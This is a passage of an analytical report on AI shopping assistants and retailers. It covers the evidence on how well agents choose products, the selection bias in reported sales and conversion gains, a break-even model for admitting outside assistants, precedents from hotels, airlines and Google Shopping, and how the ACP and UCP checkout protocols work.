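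Visits by agents have grown quickly too. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Cheq, a security company that verifies shopping agents, recorded a hundredfold rise in the 45 days after Muse and Instinct were released. But agents were still a small fraction of all traffic, and Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales.

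### How well agents choose

In autumn 2026 Visa instructed 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, 330 in all. Wahba reports that 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or at least a suitable suggestion, so the share that ended in a correct purchase was at most 57% and probably lower.

Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask. Some bought the wrong television because they never asked whether it had to work with a games console. Visa's own test suggests that model capability is still part of what holds agents back, although Forestell had written on 9 September that it was not, because AI could already find products and navigate online shops "quite well".

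Visa's test was too small to rank the 22 agents. With 15 trips each, an agent whose true success rate was 57% could easily score anywhere between about 30% and 80% by chance. The average over all 330 trips is more reliable, but it covers only three products, and two of them are electronics with long lists of specifications, which are harder to shop for than toothpaste. Visa tested personal agents, so the results don't show whether a store's own assistant or a person in a hurry would have done better.

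Visa has commercial reasons to report either high or low scores. It wants people to pay through agents, but it also sells tools to make agents safer, which look more necessary when agents fail.

Karen Webster, who runs PYMNTS, has repeated a simpler test since at least early 2025, asking general-purpose assistants to help her buy a particular brand of toaster. After the first attempt failed, she bought it on Amazon. By March 2026 the assistants had still not found it in stock at a confirmed price, and none could place the order. A test of one product is weak evidence, and these results predate both Muse and ChatGPT Wallet. But Webster's diagnosis in PYMNTS is useful because she blames the marketplace and thinks the models did well. An assistant needs live data from the shop to confirm a price, and many shops do not supply it. Better models would not solve that, though they might have asked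 about the games console.

### Whether order history helps

Jassy argues for store-specific assistants partly because they can use order history, which a general-purpose assistant lacks. Bain makes a similar argument, adding that a retailer's agent can also draw on return rates, the reasons for returns and expert reviews. The argument is plausible, but Bain does not compare an assistant's recommendations with and without those records.

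Purchase history should help most with repeat purchases. A store that sold a parent size 3 nappies in June can guess that she needs size 4 by autumn. Her past orders may not help much with a first pushchair, so the assistant has to ask about stairs, car boots and budget. One failure in Visa's test falls between these cases. A store that had sold the shopper a games console might have recommended a suitable television without asking, but a general-purpose assistant that remembered a chat about games might have done the same.

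A store could measure the value of its order records by giving two random groups of customers the same assistant, with access to order history for only one group, and comparing how often each group bought, returned goods and shopped again. Without such a comparison, Jassy's claim about history is based on Amazon having the data, with no measure of how much the data helps.

### What the assistants do for sales

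Companies that run or sell shopping assistants report large gains. The table gives their main figures and the comparison group each company used.

| Claim | Who measured it | Compared with | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $12 billion in incremental annualised sales from Rufus in 2025 | Amazon | Its estimate of sales without Rufus | Runs the assistant |
| Rufus users 60% more likely to complete a purchase | Amazon | Shoppers who did not use Rufus | Runs the assistant |
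| Sparky users' orders 35% larger | Walmart | The average customer | Runs the assistant |
| Visits from AI 60% more likely to end in a purchase | Adobe, as InternetRetailing reported | Visits from other sources | Sells marketing software |
| Orders through brands' own agents 8% larger | Salesforce | Other orders | Sells shopping agents |

An order is incremental if the store would not have received it without the assistant. Amazon's $12 billion is the only figure presented as a measure of such sales. It is annualised, which normally means that a company has scaled up sales from a shorter period to a year, so it is not necessarily the total for orders Amazon shipped in 2025. Reports tend to omit this qualification. Wahba, for example, citing the consultancy Kearney, gives the figure as $12 billion in incremental sales last year, or 2% of Amazon's total business. Amazon has the data to make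 a sound estimate, but Bain repeats the number without saying how Amazon reached it.

The other rows compare people who used an assistant with people who did not. These groups may already have differed in ways that affect the result, a problem called selection. Someone who asks Sparky to plan a birthday party probably came with a longer shopping list than someone who wanted a pint of milk, so she would probably have placed a larger order even without Sparky.

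In a survey after Black Friday 2026, shoppers who used AI for all or most of their purchases expected to spend 46% more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). Their orders could be larger simply because they had more money. Kohl's chief executive, Michael Bender, has also noticed that agentic shopping attracts customers who spend more than average.

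Selection affects comparisons between companies as well. According to TMTPost, Salesforce reported in November 2026 that brands with shopping agents were increasing sales seven times as fast as brands without them. The Agile Brand Guide put the advantage at 69% for Cyber Week. Fast-growing brands have more money for new software, so their growth may have led them to adopt agents rather than resulted from using them. A ratio of two growth rates can also be large when the difference between them is small. For example, a brand growing at 7% is growing seven times as fast as one growing at 1%.

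Salesforce found that shoppers who ordered through a brand's agent spent 8% more per order but bought 23% more items, so the average item was about 12% cheaper. The agents may lead shoppers to add small extras, or people buying many inexpensive items may be more likely to use them.

### How conversion can rise without extra orders

Adobe's figure for conversion, the share of visits that end in a purchase, needs the most care because retailers quote it so often. InternetRetailing reported in September 2026 that AI-driven visits converted at a 60% higher rate than other visits. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reported an advantage of 90% that month and 72% on Cyber Monday.

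An AI assistant can raise a shop's conversion rate without increasing its sales. Suppose 1,000 shoppers visit a baby shop's site and 30 of them buy, a conversion rate of 3%. If an assistant had first told 375 of the shoppers who didn't buy that the shop's pushchairs were too wide for their cars, those shoppers would not have visited. The same 30 sales from the remaining 625 visitors would give a conversion rate of 4.8%, which is 60% higher.

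The same arithmetic can hide a loss or a gain, as three versions of the example show.

| What the assistant does | Visits | Orders | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; all 1,000 shoppers visit | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Answers 375 who would not have bought | 625 | 30 | 4.8% |
| Also sends 5 of the buyers to a rival | 620 | 25 | 4.0% |
| Answers the 375 and brings 10 new buyers | 635 | 40 | 6.3% |

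When the assistant sends five buyers elsewhere, the shop loses a sixth of its orders, but its conversion rate rises by a third. A manager who tracked only conversion would mistake the loss for an improvement.

Adobe also found that Cyber Monday visitors from AI were 51% less likely to leave immediately, viewed 47% more pages and were 67% more likely to add a product to the basket. Assistants could produce this pattern either by matching people to the right shop or by keeping idle browsers away. The conversion advantage grew from 17% on Cyber Monday 2025 to 72% in 2026, which also fits both explanations, because a better assistant makes better matches and answers more questions before anyone clicks.

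Revenue per visit can mislead in the same way. On Cyber Monday 2026, it was 103% higher for AI visits and conversion was 72% higher, so the average order must have been about 18% larger. In September, revenue per visit was 83% higher and conversion was 90% higher, so the average order was about 4% smaller. In both periods, most of the extra revenue per visit came from higher conversion.

### An experiment that would separate the two effects

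A store can test its own assistant with a randomised trial, hiding it from a random half of its customers and leaving it on for the rest. It would count every order from each half, including orders from customers who had the assistant but never opened it. Comparing only the people who opened it would bring back selection bias, because they may differ from other customers. In the baby shop's case, each group of 1,000 would place about 30 orders if the assistant merely answered idle questions. If it brought ten new buyers, the group with the assistant would place about 40 orders and the other group about 30.

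The groups would have to be much larger than 1,000, because chance alone can raise orders from 30 to 40. To detect a rise in conversion from 3.0% to 3.3%, a store would need roughly 50,000 customers in each group, which is easy for Amazon and Walmart but impossible for a small baby shop. The trial should also subtract returns and run for several weeks, because an assistant may bring forward a purchase that the customer would have made the following month.

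An outside assistant is harder to test because the shop never sees the 375 people who got their answer in the chat and didn't visit. OpenAI could show the shop's products to a random half of ChatGPT's users and withhold them from the other half. The two companies would then have to match users to orders, including direct orders from people who weren't shown the products. Those direct orders are essential because they show how many customers the shop would have had anyway.

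A store could test this on its own by admitting outside agents in some regions, blocking them in others, and comparing total orders. But AI accounts for under 1% of visits, so even if those visits converted at a rate 72% above average, they would produce less than 2% of orders. The store would have to detect a change of that size or smaller among all the other differences in sales between regions.

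## Reaching more shoppers versus losing data and contact

An order that arrives through an outside assistant usually earns the store less than the same order on its own site, because the store pays fees and loses advertising revenue and contact with the shopper. Admitting the assistant therefore adds some orders but lowers the profit on others that the store would have had anyway. This means a store can't decide whether to admit an assistant from the number of extra orders alone.

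### The break-even share

Let D be the value of an order to the store when the shopper comes directly. D includes the margin on the goods, the advertising income from her visit and the value of being able to contact her again. Let A be the value of the same order through the assistant, after any fee. Let i be the share of the assistant's orders that are incremental, or new to the store.

On each incremental order the store gains A. On each of the others it receives A in place of D, so it loses D − A. Averaged over all the assistant's orders, admission gains iA and loses (1 − i)(D − A), and it pays when

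iA > (1 − i)(D − A)

The right-hand side multiplies out to D − A − iD + iA. Taking iA from both sides and rearranging leaves iD > D − A, or

i > (D − A)/D

A store gains from an assistant only if the share of the assistant's orders that are new exceeds the share of an order's value that is lost when it comes through the assistant. If a quarter of the value is lost, more than a quarter of the orders must be new. It is quicker to compare A with D(1 − i), where A is the value of an order through the assistant, D is the value of a direct order, and i is the share of the assistant's orders that are new.

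### Two stores with different answers

The figures in this table are invented. Both stores make a $10 margin on a $100 order, and the assistant charges each $2. The large platform also sells ads on its pages and has many regular customers. The small shop sells no ads, and few of its customers return.

| Value of a $100 order | Platform, direct | Platform, through assistant | Small shop, direct | Small shop, through assistant |
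|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the goods | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Assistant's fee | none | −$2 | none | −$2 |
| Advertising income | $4 | none | none | none |
| Profit expected from later orders | $3 | $1 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Total | D = $17 | A = $9 | D = $11 | A = $8.50 |
| Break-even i | 47% | | 23% | |

The platform's threshold is (17 − 9)/17, or 47%, and the shop's is (11 − 8.5)/11, or 23%. Suppose the assistant delivers 100 orders to each store, 30 of them new. The platform earns $900 by admitting the assistant, but would earn $1,190 by refusing it, because the other 70 shoppers would have come direct. The shop earns $850 by admitting it and $770 by refusing. The platform therefore earns more by refusing and the shop by admitting, although both pay the same fee and make the same margin.

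The assistant's fee matters less to the platform than the platform's own advertising does. Even if the assistant charged nothing, 35% of the orders would have to be new for the platform to break even. If only 20% were new, the platform would break even only if the assistant's owner paid it $2.60 an order. The small shop would break even at a fee of $1.70.

The incremental share probably differs between the two stores as well. Market share gives a rough guess at i. If the shoppers a store turns away spread across stores as online shoppers generally do, the store recovers a fraction of them equal to its market share, and i is the fraction it loses. Amazon has 61% of online purchases of electronics and 48% of those of clothing and accessories, according to Webster, in *What Happens to Stores When AI Agents Do the Shopping*. On this assumption i would be 39% for Amazon in electronics, 52% in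 clothing, and 99% for a shop with 1% of either market. A company in Amazon's position with the invented platform's threshold of 47% would refuse the assistant in electronics and admit it in clothing. The guess leaves out Prime membership, which should bring more people back to Amazon, and the possibility that people who shop through assistants are less attached to any one store.

D is lower for a shop that pays for its visitors. If the small shop spends $4 on Google ads for each order, a direct order is worth $7, which is less than the $8.50 it earns through the assistant, so it should admit the assistant whatever i is. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, has said it is unclear what chat shopping brings retailers "other than disintermediating Google", according to AI Central's *The Checkout Wars* (2026). A shop that gets most of its customers through Google ads would still benefit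 from replacing Google with a cheaper intermediary.

Both cases assume fixed prices. In Guo and colleagues' model, sellers change their prices once AI compares more products, and the AI sends some buyers to goods that the platform does not host. The platform can then earn less profit than it would without AI, even with the AI design that is best for it. The $10 margin in the table may therefore shrink as more shoppers use assistants, even on direct orders.

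### Each store joins and all of them lose

The value of i depends on what a parent does when ChatGPT cannot buy from the shop she would have chosen. She may open the shop's own site, buy a pushchair from another shop, or ask a second assistant that the shop does admit. In the last case, the shop gains very little by refusing ChatGPT.

Rivals' decisions matter because they determine what else the assistant can offer. Suppose two identical baby shops, each with the small shop's D of $11 and A of $8.50, share 100 customers equally. Forty of them, 20 from each shop, now prefer to buy through an assistant, and the other 60 still order direct. If only one shop admits the assistant, all 40 buy there. If both admit it, the 40 split evenly, and if neither does, they order direct as before.

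| | Shop 2 refuses | Shop 2 admits |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop 1 refuses** | Each earns $550 | Shop 1 earns $330, shop 2 earns $670 |
| **Shop 1 admits** | Shop 1 earns $670, shop 2 earns $330 | Each earns $500 |

Each shop earns more by admitting the assistant, whatever the other shop does. So both admit it, and each ends up $50 worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Of the $100 the two shops lose in total, $80 is fees and $20 is the value of lost contact with their customers.

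When shop 1 joins alone, 20 of its 40 assistant orders come from shop 2's customers, so i is 50%. Once both have joined, either shop would lose all 20 of its assistant orders by leaving, so i is 100% for each, although together they have gained no orders. Each shop could run a perfect experiment, find that every assistant order was incremental, and still be worse off than before the assistant existed. The loss disappears only if, for every 100 existing customers, the assistant finds about 12 who would otherwise have bought from neither shop.

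Fees can rise once both shops depend on the assistant. With i at 100%, each shop does better by staying as long as an assistant order earns anything, which in this example holds until the fee reaches $10.50. In Chain Drug Review, Sebok describes the result as stores paying "digital rent" on their own shoppers.

An agreement among the shops to refuse together would probably breach competition law. A shop could instead charge less on its own site to give shoppers a reason to buy there directly. Edelman explains in *Price Coherence* that when prices are the same everywhere, buyers pick the most convenient route and leave the seller to pay for it. He gives the example of air travel, where online agencies charged airlines roughly $12 for a connecting domestic round trip. Few passengers would have paid that fee themselves, but no single airline wanted to withdraw because it would lose too many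 sales. Edelman and his co-author Julian Wright found that competition among intermediaries makes the problem worse.

A discount for direct orders may not be enough to change where shoppers buy. *Beyond price* (2026), a study of bookings at five full-service hotels, found that price differences between booking sites had only a limited effect on which site guests used. The site's market power and the particular hotel also mattered.

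### Whether shoppers use one assistant or several

The two baby shops are in a weak position because each of the 40 customers uses one assistant and doesn't look anywhere else. Economists study this situation as a two-sided market, in which a platform serves two groups that each gain from the other's presence. Oxera's *Home advantage* (2020) groups Google, Mastercard and Amazon with early auction houses and the village matchmaker.

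Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, compared a single platform, competing platforms where everyone joins only one, and "competing bottlenecks", now usually called competitive bottlenecks. In the last case, one group joins every platform (multi-homing), while members of the other group each use only one (single-homing). In the version published in 2006, Armstrong wrote that "platforms have monopoly power over providing access to their singlehoming customers". Platforms use this power to charge the multi-homing group a high price. They pass much of the profit to the single-homing group through low or zero prices, because they compete for those customers.

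Stores are joining several AI assistants at once. Etsy, Target and Walmart all put their goods on ChatGPT in 2025, and in January 2026 all three also joined Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, Retail Dive reported. If each shopper relies on one assistant, a store that leaves ChatGPT cannot reach ChatGPT's users through Gemini. OpenAI could then give shoppers a free assistant and recover the cost from stores. But OpenAI has less power over a store if shoppers also ask another assistant, such as Muse, or open the store's app before they buy.

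Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, showed that sellers do not always pay higher fees when they can join several platforms instead of one. Their simplest case leaves out the benefits that sellers and buyers bring each other. Sellers differ in how well each platform suits them, and t is the loss from the worst possible fit. When sellers can join only one platform, the fee is the platform's cost plus t. When they can join both, each platform sets a monopoly fee, halfway between its cost and what joining is worth to a perfectly matched seller.

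Suppose that serving a store costs the platform nothing, t is $1 and joining is worth $1.80 to a store. The fee is $1 if stores can join only one assistant and 90 cents if they can join both. Cutting the fee wins more stores when they can join both, because a badly matched store then compares joining with staying out, rather than with joining a rival that suits it better. Each assistant signs up 90% of stores instead of half, so it earns more despite the lower fee. If joining is worth $3 and the other assumptions are unchanged, the fee when stores can join both is $2, twice the fee when they can join only one. The stores that gain most from assistants are therefore the most exposed to the bottleneck.

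Belleflamme and Peitz cite a counterexample from other economists, the personal computer. Most people use one operating system and most developers write for several, yet the systems' owners charge developers little or nothing and make their money from users. An assistant's owner might do the same while it needs stores to make its service useful, but the theory does not show how long that would last.

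### Hotels that left Expedia

Mikey Vu, head of Bain's retail AI practice, said that retailers remember how travel aggregators captured the start of the customer's search, according to AI Central. In 2012, several large hotel chains in Norway refused to renew their contracts with Expedia, the online travel agency. Morten Thorvaldsen of Thon Hotels said that Expedia's commissions ran from 18% to 25% and objected that hotels could not set their own prices on their websites, Newsinenglish.no reported.

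*Substitution Between Online Distribution Channels* (Cazaubiel, Cure and colleagues, 2018) estimates where guests of one of these chains would go if it closed one of its online channels. The study uses every booking the chain took at 13 hotels in and around Oslo from January 2013 to November 2016. The chain's rooms were missing from Expedia until the autumn of 2015. The figures below come from a 2019 version of the study, as reproduced by Melchior, a French economics-teaching site.

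| If the chain leaves | Guests who go to a rival hotel | Guests who use the other agency | Guests who book on the chain's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia | 42% | 43% (Booking) | 15% |
| Booking | 53% | 34% (Expedia) | 13% |

The hotel's version of i is 42% for Expedia, below the invented platform's threshold of 47%. Refusing would therefore earn more if everyone who stayed with the store came direct. Suppose instead that the platform refused one assistant and admitted another on the same terms, and its shoppers divided among the options as the hotel's guests did. Of every 100 orders, 15 would come direct at $17 and 43 would come through the second assistant at $9, for a total of $642, compared with $900 from admitting both. Refusing one assistant therefore achieves little unless the store refuses them all or its shoppers have no other assistant to use.

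The 2018 version of the study found that most of the guests who stayed with the hotel would book direct, whereas the 2019 version estimated that nearly three-quarters of them would go to Booking. In the invented case, refusing would pay only if at least 48 of the 58 remaining shoppers came direct, which is far more than a bare majority. Still, the difference between the two versions shows how much the estimate depends on the demand model.

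Leaving Expedia also improved the terms for Nordic Choice, the largest hotel chain in Scandinavia. In 2013 the chain reported that Expedia had cut its commission to less than 15% and dropped the rule against lower prices elsewhere, according to Cazaubiel and colleagues. Several chains had left in the same year, so Expedia was short of Norwegian rooms, and each chain risked less because guests could not find all its rivals on Expedia either. A store can therefore gain from refusing an assistant for a while, even if it always plans to return.

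The comparison between hotels and shops fails on cost. A room that stays empty tonight earns nothing, so a hotel can pay a 15% commission and still profit from an extra guest. A shop with a 10% margin would lose $5 on each $100 order at that commission. Hotels' own sites also carry little advertising, so they are a better guide to small shops than to Amazon. Online agencies take about 10% to 20% of the room rate but may help new and independent hotels enter the market, as Ennis, Ivaldi and Lagos noted. ChatGPT might give a little-known baby shop the same help.

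### An airline that withheld its fares

American Airlines tried something similar on a much larger scale. In April 2023 it began withdrawing at least 40% of its fares from the traditional systems that travel agents use to compare and book flights, according to Business Travel News' *Robert Isom* (2024). Travel Weekly's *American's Q2* (2025) put the share at more than half. The airline wanted people to book on its website, in its app or through a newer data connection, and it also cut most of its corporate sales team.

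By the second quarter of 2024, American Airlines' share of US bookings made through travel agencies was 11% below normal, according to Travel Weekly's *American Airlines says it is gradually winning back corporate business* (2024). The channel had brought in $14 billion in 2023. Travel Weekly's *Alienating travel agencies could cost American Airlines $1.5 billion* (2024) reported that the airline expected to lose that much revenue in 2024, which is about 11% of the channel's 2023 total. "We over-indexed on directs," said Robert Isom, its chief executive.

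American abandoned the policy in late May 2024, after about 14 months, and had recovered close to three-quarters of the lost share by mid-2025. Chipkin (2026), in *American Airlines Executives Say Indirect Market Share Loss Has Been Recaptured*, reported Isom's statement that the airline had won back the rest. The recovery took well over a year, so a store that refuses assistants as an experiment can't count on regaining its earlier position as soon as it readmits them.

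American's loss probably overstates what a shop would lose. Many of the airline's customers in this channel were business travellers whose employers often tell them which agency to use, so changing airlines was easier for them than booking direct. A shopper who can't find a shop in ChatGPT can open the shop's site in a few seconds. The airline's figure also measures lost revenue without subtracting any savings on agents' fees, and cuts to its sales team must have caused part of the loss.

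### Amazon without Google Shopping

On 21 July 2025, Amazon's ads appeared in about 60% of the Google Shopping auctions that a typical competing US retailer entered. Two days later the share was zero, and it was still zero a year later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Left US Google Shopping A Year Ago & Never Came Back* (2026). Amazon also left Google Shopping in Britain, Germany and more than a dozen other countries, but returned to all of them within a month.

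Neither company has explained the withdrawal. After a shorter pause that spring, Mark Ballard of the advertising agency Tinuiti had suggested that Amazon might be testing whether the ads produced incremental sales. If so, Amazon probably found a low i in the United States, since it stayed away through the Christmas season and another Prime Day. It may have found a higher i abroad, where fewer people start on Amazon by habit. Amazon kept buying text ads in Google's US search results, so it had not given up on reaching Google's users.

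Target, Etsy and Wayfair increased their activity on Google Shopping while Amazon was away, according to Digiday's *Amazon reverses its Google Shopping retreat, making life harder for performance buyers*. The software firm Optmyzr compared 6,137 advertisers' accounts before and after Amazon's exit and found that clicks rose 7.8% while the value of the resulting sales fell 5.5% (Search Engine Land, 2025). Some of the extra clicks may have come from people who looked at a rival's product and then bought on Amazon, which would also point to a low i. But Optmyzr measured only seven days, and some of those people may have bought from the rival later.

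Leaving Google Shopping was a milder step than blocking an assistant. Amazon stopped paying for clicks, and people searching Google could still find it in the unpaid results. Part of the loss also fell on the marketplace sellers whose goods Amazon had been advertising. By contrast, a shopper whose assistant cannot use Amazon sees only other stores' goods and can buy one without leaving the conversation. Search Engine Journal warned other retailers not to conclude that Google Shopping brings them nothing, because few have Amazon's app traffic or customer loyalty.

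### Losing the customer altogether

Webster compares assistants to a toll bridge and asks why a store that shoppers already go to directly would want one. She accepts this argument for Amazon but calls eBay's decision to take the same position "the ultimate head-scratcher". The counterargument is that a store like Amazon can lose its place as the destination. Katherine Black, a retail partner at the consultancy Kearney, told Retail Dive that she doesn't think having its own assistant lets a retailer avoid joining the general ones, because shoppers are moving to the general ones. In a Deloitte survey cited in the same article, 81% of retail executives expected generative AI to weaken brand loyalty by 2027, though executives' expectations are a weak guide to what shoppers will do.

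This reply changes the calculation, because a refused shopper may take her later orders elsewhere too. Let L be the value of the direct orders that she would otherwise have gone on to place. Refusing her now costs the store A + L whenever she leaves, and the threshold falls to

i > (D − A)/(D + L)

If each departing shopper takes one later order with her, L equals D and the threshold halves. It drops from 47% to 24% for the invented platform and from 23% to 11% for the small shop. With i at 30%, the platform should now admit the assistant, though it was right to refuse it before.

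The lower threshold assumes that the shopper places her second order directly with the store, but admitting the assistant can lead her to order through it again. The store then earns A twice if it admits the assistant and, if it refuses, D twice from the shoppers who would have come direct, so the threshold goes back to 47%. Amazon's choice therefore depends partly on whether someone who buys a pushchair through Muse opens Amazon's app for the car seat or asks Muse again.

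A small shop has less to fear from the shopper's habit of buying through the assistant, because without it she might never have heard of the shop. If its terms with the assistant's owner allow, the shop can put a card in the pushchair box with its web address and a discount on the matching rain cover, and some of those second orders will then come direct.

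## How stores let outside agents in

A store that admits an outside assistant must choose how much of the purchase the assistant may carry out. A small baby shop can send ChatGPT a list of its pushchairs and wait for people to click through to its site. Walmart plans to let an agent buy through a customer's Walmart account and spend up to a limit without asking her. Most stores that admit agents allow something between the two, and some have changed their approach within a year.

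### From a link to an account profile

The smallest step a store can take is to provide a product feed, a file that lists each item with its price, stock, picture and description. The assistant shows the shopper an item from the file with a link, and the shopper pays on the store's own site. The store shares only facts that anyone could read on its pages.

Even providing a product feed takes work. Only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read, according to a survey cited in PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). That would help explain why Webster's assistants could not confirm the price of a toaster.

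A store can also put its own assistant inside a general-purpose one, as Walmart does with Sparky in ChatGPT. In Gemini, Sparky takes over the basket once a shopper picks a Walmart item, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The plan Walmart and Google announced in January 2026 differed slightly, with shoppers searching, filling a basket and checking out in the chat with Google Pay, according to Digiday's *Walmart says ‘open partnerships’ are central to its AI strategy*. RetailWire reported that items chosen there could join a basket the shopper had already started at Walmart or its warehouse chain, Sam's Club.

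Daniel Danker, who runs product and design at Walmart, doesn't expect outside assistants to cut the company off from its customers. In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, he argues that Walmart's range, prices and speed make it appear often in ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers, and that its own agent, Sparky, then gives shoppers a Walmart-run experience inside those assistants. He told Modern Retail (2026) that people who shop in ChatGPT still want a reputable retailer so that they can return things easily. These arguments are less reassuring for a shop that most Americans don't already know. It must first win the assistant's recommendation, since even Sparky takes over only after the shopper has picked a Walmart product over, say, Target's.

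When checkout happens inside the assistant, the store also hands over the screen where the shopper pays. Retailers disagree about this step. PYMNTS reported that QVC, the television shopping company, lets agents complete purchases, while Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.

A store does not necessarily give up more by letting an agent do more. An account profile lets the agent do the most, because it shops as a registered helper within the customer's store account. But the agent's searches and orders all pass through the store's systems, so the store may learn more about the purchase than it would from a sale in the chat.

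### One purchase through a checkout protocol

Suppose the parent asks ChatGPT for a pushchair under $300 and picks one from a shop that supports the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). The steps below follow the specification that OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025. Later versions have extended it.

ChatGPT finds products through the shop's feed. The shop marks each product as available for search only or for search and purchase, and at launch it could refresh the feed as often as every 15 minutes. For example, ChatGPT shows a shopper a pushchair at $279, and she chooses to buy it.

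ChatGPT then opens a checkout session with the shop's server, sending the product's code, the quantity and, if it has one, her delivery address. The server returns the basket with the current price, delivery options, sales tax, total and a status that shows whether it is ready for payment. This reply overrides the feed, so if the pushchair has just sold out, the reply shows that. Every change she makes produces a new reply with a new total.

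Delivery costs $9 and sales tax at 8% adds $22.32, for a total of $310.32. That is over her budget, although the price in the feed was within it. The shop is responsible for calculating the total correctly, but no step in the protocol checks it against her original request. She has to notice the problem herself unless ChatGPT points it out.

To pay, ChatGPT sends her card details to a payment processor such as Stripe, together with an allowance that specifies the shop, the checkout session, the maximum charge and an expiry time. The processor returns a token, a code that stands in for the card and works only within those limits. ChatGPT passes the token to the shop, which charges $310.32 through its own processor and never receives the card number from ChatGPT. The shop can still refuse the order, for instance if its fraud checks flag it.

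Once the payment goes through, the shop creates an order in its own system and sends ChatGPT an order number and a link. It also sends ChatGPT later changes, such as dispatch or cancellation. If the pushchair is too wide for her car, she asks the shop for a refund. The shop pays it and sends ChatGPT an update with the amount and whether it went to her card or to store credit. Her right to a refund depends on the shop's returns policy, which the protocol doesn't govern.

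Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) has a similar sequence of basket, payment and order, but it starts with a file that the shop publishes at a fixed address on its own website. The file lists the functions and payment methods the shop supports. The agent has its own profile, and the two sides use the functions they have in common. A shop can therefore offer checkout without order tracking, or add discounts later.

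Three features of UCP affect the customer relationship. With account linking, the parent signs in on the shop's page and permits the assistant to act in her account without giving it her password. The shop can then apply her member prices and recognise her as a returning customer. UCP also has a status for baskets that need a person. If a shop has to ask which floor to deliver a wardrobe to, and the protocol doesn't support that question, the shop sends back a link and she finishes on its site. Finally, an optional field records whether she agrees to marketing, which determines whether the shop may write to her about a car seat nine months later.

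| Step | What the assistant's owner learns | What the store learns |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Her request, and the products she looked at and rejected | Nothing, unless she picks its product |
| Basket | Product, quantity and address | The same, plus her name and contact details |
| Price and stock check | Final price, tax and delivery options | The same |
| Payment | Amount, and the card if she keeps it with the assistant | Amount, and a token it can charge |
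| Order | Order number and delivery status | The full order record |
| Refund | Amount and form of refund | The reason, and the condition of the goods |

The store is the merchant of record under both protocols, but a store that loses the sale learns the least. If the parent rejected its pushchair because the hood looked flimsy, only the assistant's owner knows this, and neither protocol requires it to tell the store.

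### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI built ACP for Instant Checkout, which it launched on 29 September 2025. The feature began with Etsy's US sellers, handled one item at a time, and was supposed to add more than a million Shopify merchants. Shoppers paid nothing extra, and sellers paid OpenAI a fee on each completed sale. The Information reported in January 2026 that Shopify merchants' fee would be 4%, on top of their usual card-processing charges. That is $11.16 on a $279 pushchair. For the small baby shop in the previous section's invented example, a fee of $4 instead of $2 on a $100 order would raise the share of orders that must be new from 23% to 41%.

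Walmart joined about two weeks after the launch (Walmart, 2025). Etsy was the original launch partner, although PPC Land's *Walmart's ChatGPT checkout flopped* gives that role to Walmart. According to EMARKETER, the arrangement linked Walmart accounts to ChatGPT automatically and left out fresh food. Few of the promised Shopify merchants went live, and press reports in early 2026 counted a few dozen at most.

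The best-known evidence of how shoppers responded to the feature is Walmart's conversion rate in the chat, which was about a third of the rate for links to its site. Danker gave WIRED the figure in March 2026, and Search Engine Land reported that he called the experience "unsatisfying". Everyone in the comparison had started in ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't show how ChatGPT's users compare with people who open Walmart's own app.

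The gap is also hard to interpret because Walmart has not said it ran an experiment. The 200,000 or so products with in-chat checkout may have differed from those that required a click. People who follow a link have also shown some intention to buy, while people who only see a "buy" button in a chat have not. Suppose 1,000 people see a pushchair with a button in the chat and ten buy it, a rate of 1%. Another 1,000 see it with a link, 300 click and nine of those buy, a rate of 3%. Conversion in the chat would be one-third as high even though the chat sold one more pushchair. Danker did not say how Walmart counted the people who didn't buy.

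Walmart's decision to drop the feature, made with the full figures, is better evidence of disappointment than the ratio. But Walmart also had other reasons to leave. Shoppers who buy groceries one item at a time will wonder how many boxes are coming, and Walmart wanted customers signed in with their usual baskets. Danker had already called the in-chat version the "most rudimentary" form of the experience at a conference on 4 March and predicted that it would disappear within a month, according to SureBright (2026), a company that sells product warranties through merchants.

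Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that by late March OpenAI had pulled back too and was giving merchants more control, though the clothing chain Gap was trying checkout inside a chat. ChatGPT was still placing orders through the protocol, ACP, in Cyber Week 2026, after the feature had ended.

### Paying without a merchant agreement

OpenAI's Instant Checkout had stalled at the step of signing up stores. ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, removes that step. Wallet connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard, Wahba reported, so an agent can pay at a store's ordinary checkout with a card the store already accepts.

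The store makes an ordinary card sale on its own site, so it handles the delivery and gets the order record and the customer's email address. Because it has no contract with OpenAI, it has no say in how the agent presents its goods, and OpenAI has no obvious way to charge it a commission. For now, OpenAI and its Pro subscribers pay for the feature. Stores can block the agent, so Wallet's usefulness depends on how many allow it.

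Other payment companies want a role in the same transaction. Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* described a deal, due to start in 2026, under which purchases in ChatGPT would include PayPal's buyer and seller protection, parcel tracking and dispute handling. Mastercard issues tokens that tie an agent to one user, so the payment identifies the customer the agent was acting for. A store usually cannot tell this from the agent's clicks alone.

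### Walmart's rules for agents

On 21 October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, an Agent Gateway, and new terms for AI agents. By then people had downloaded Meta's Muse more than 10 million times, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), so Walmart was setting rules for agents that were coming anyway.

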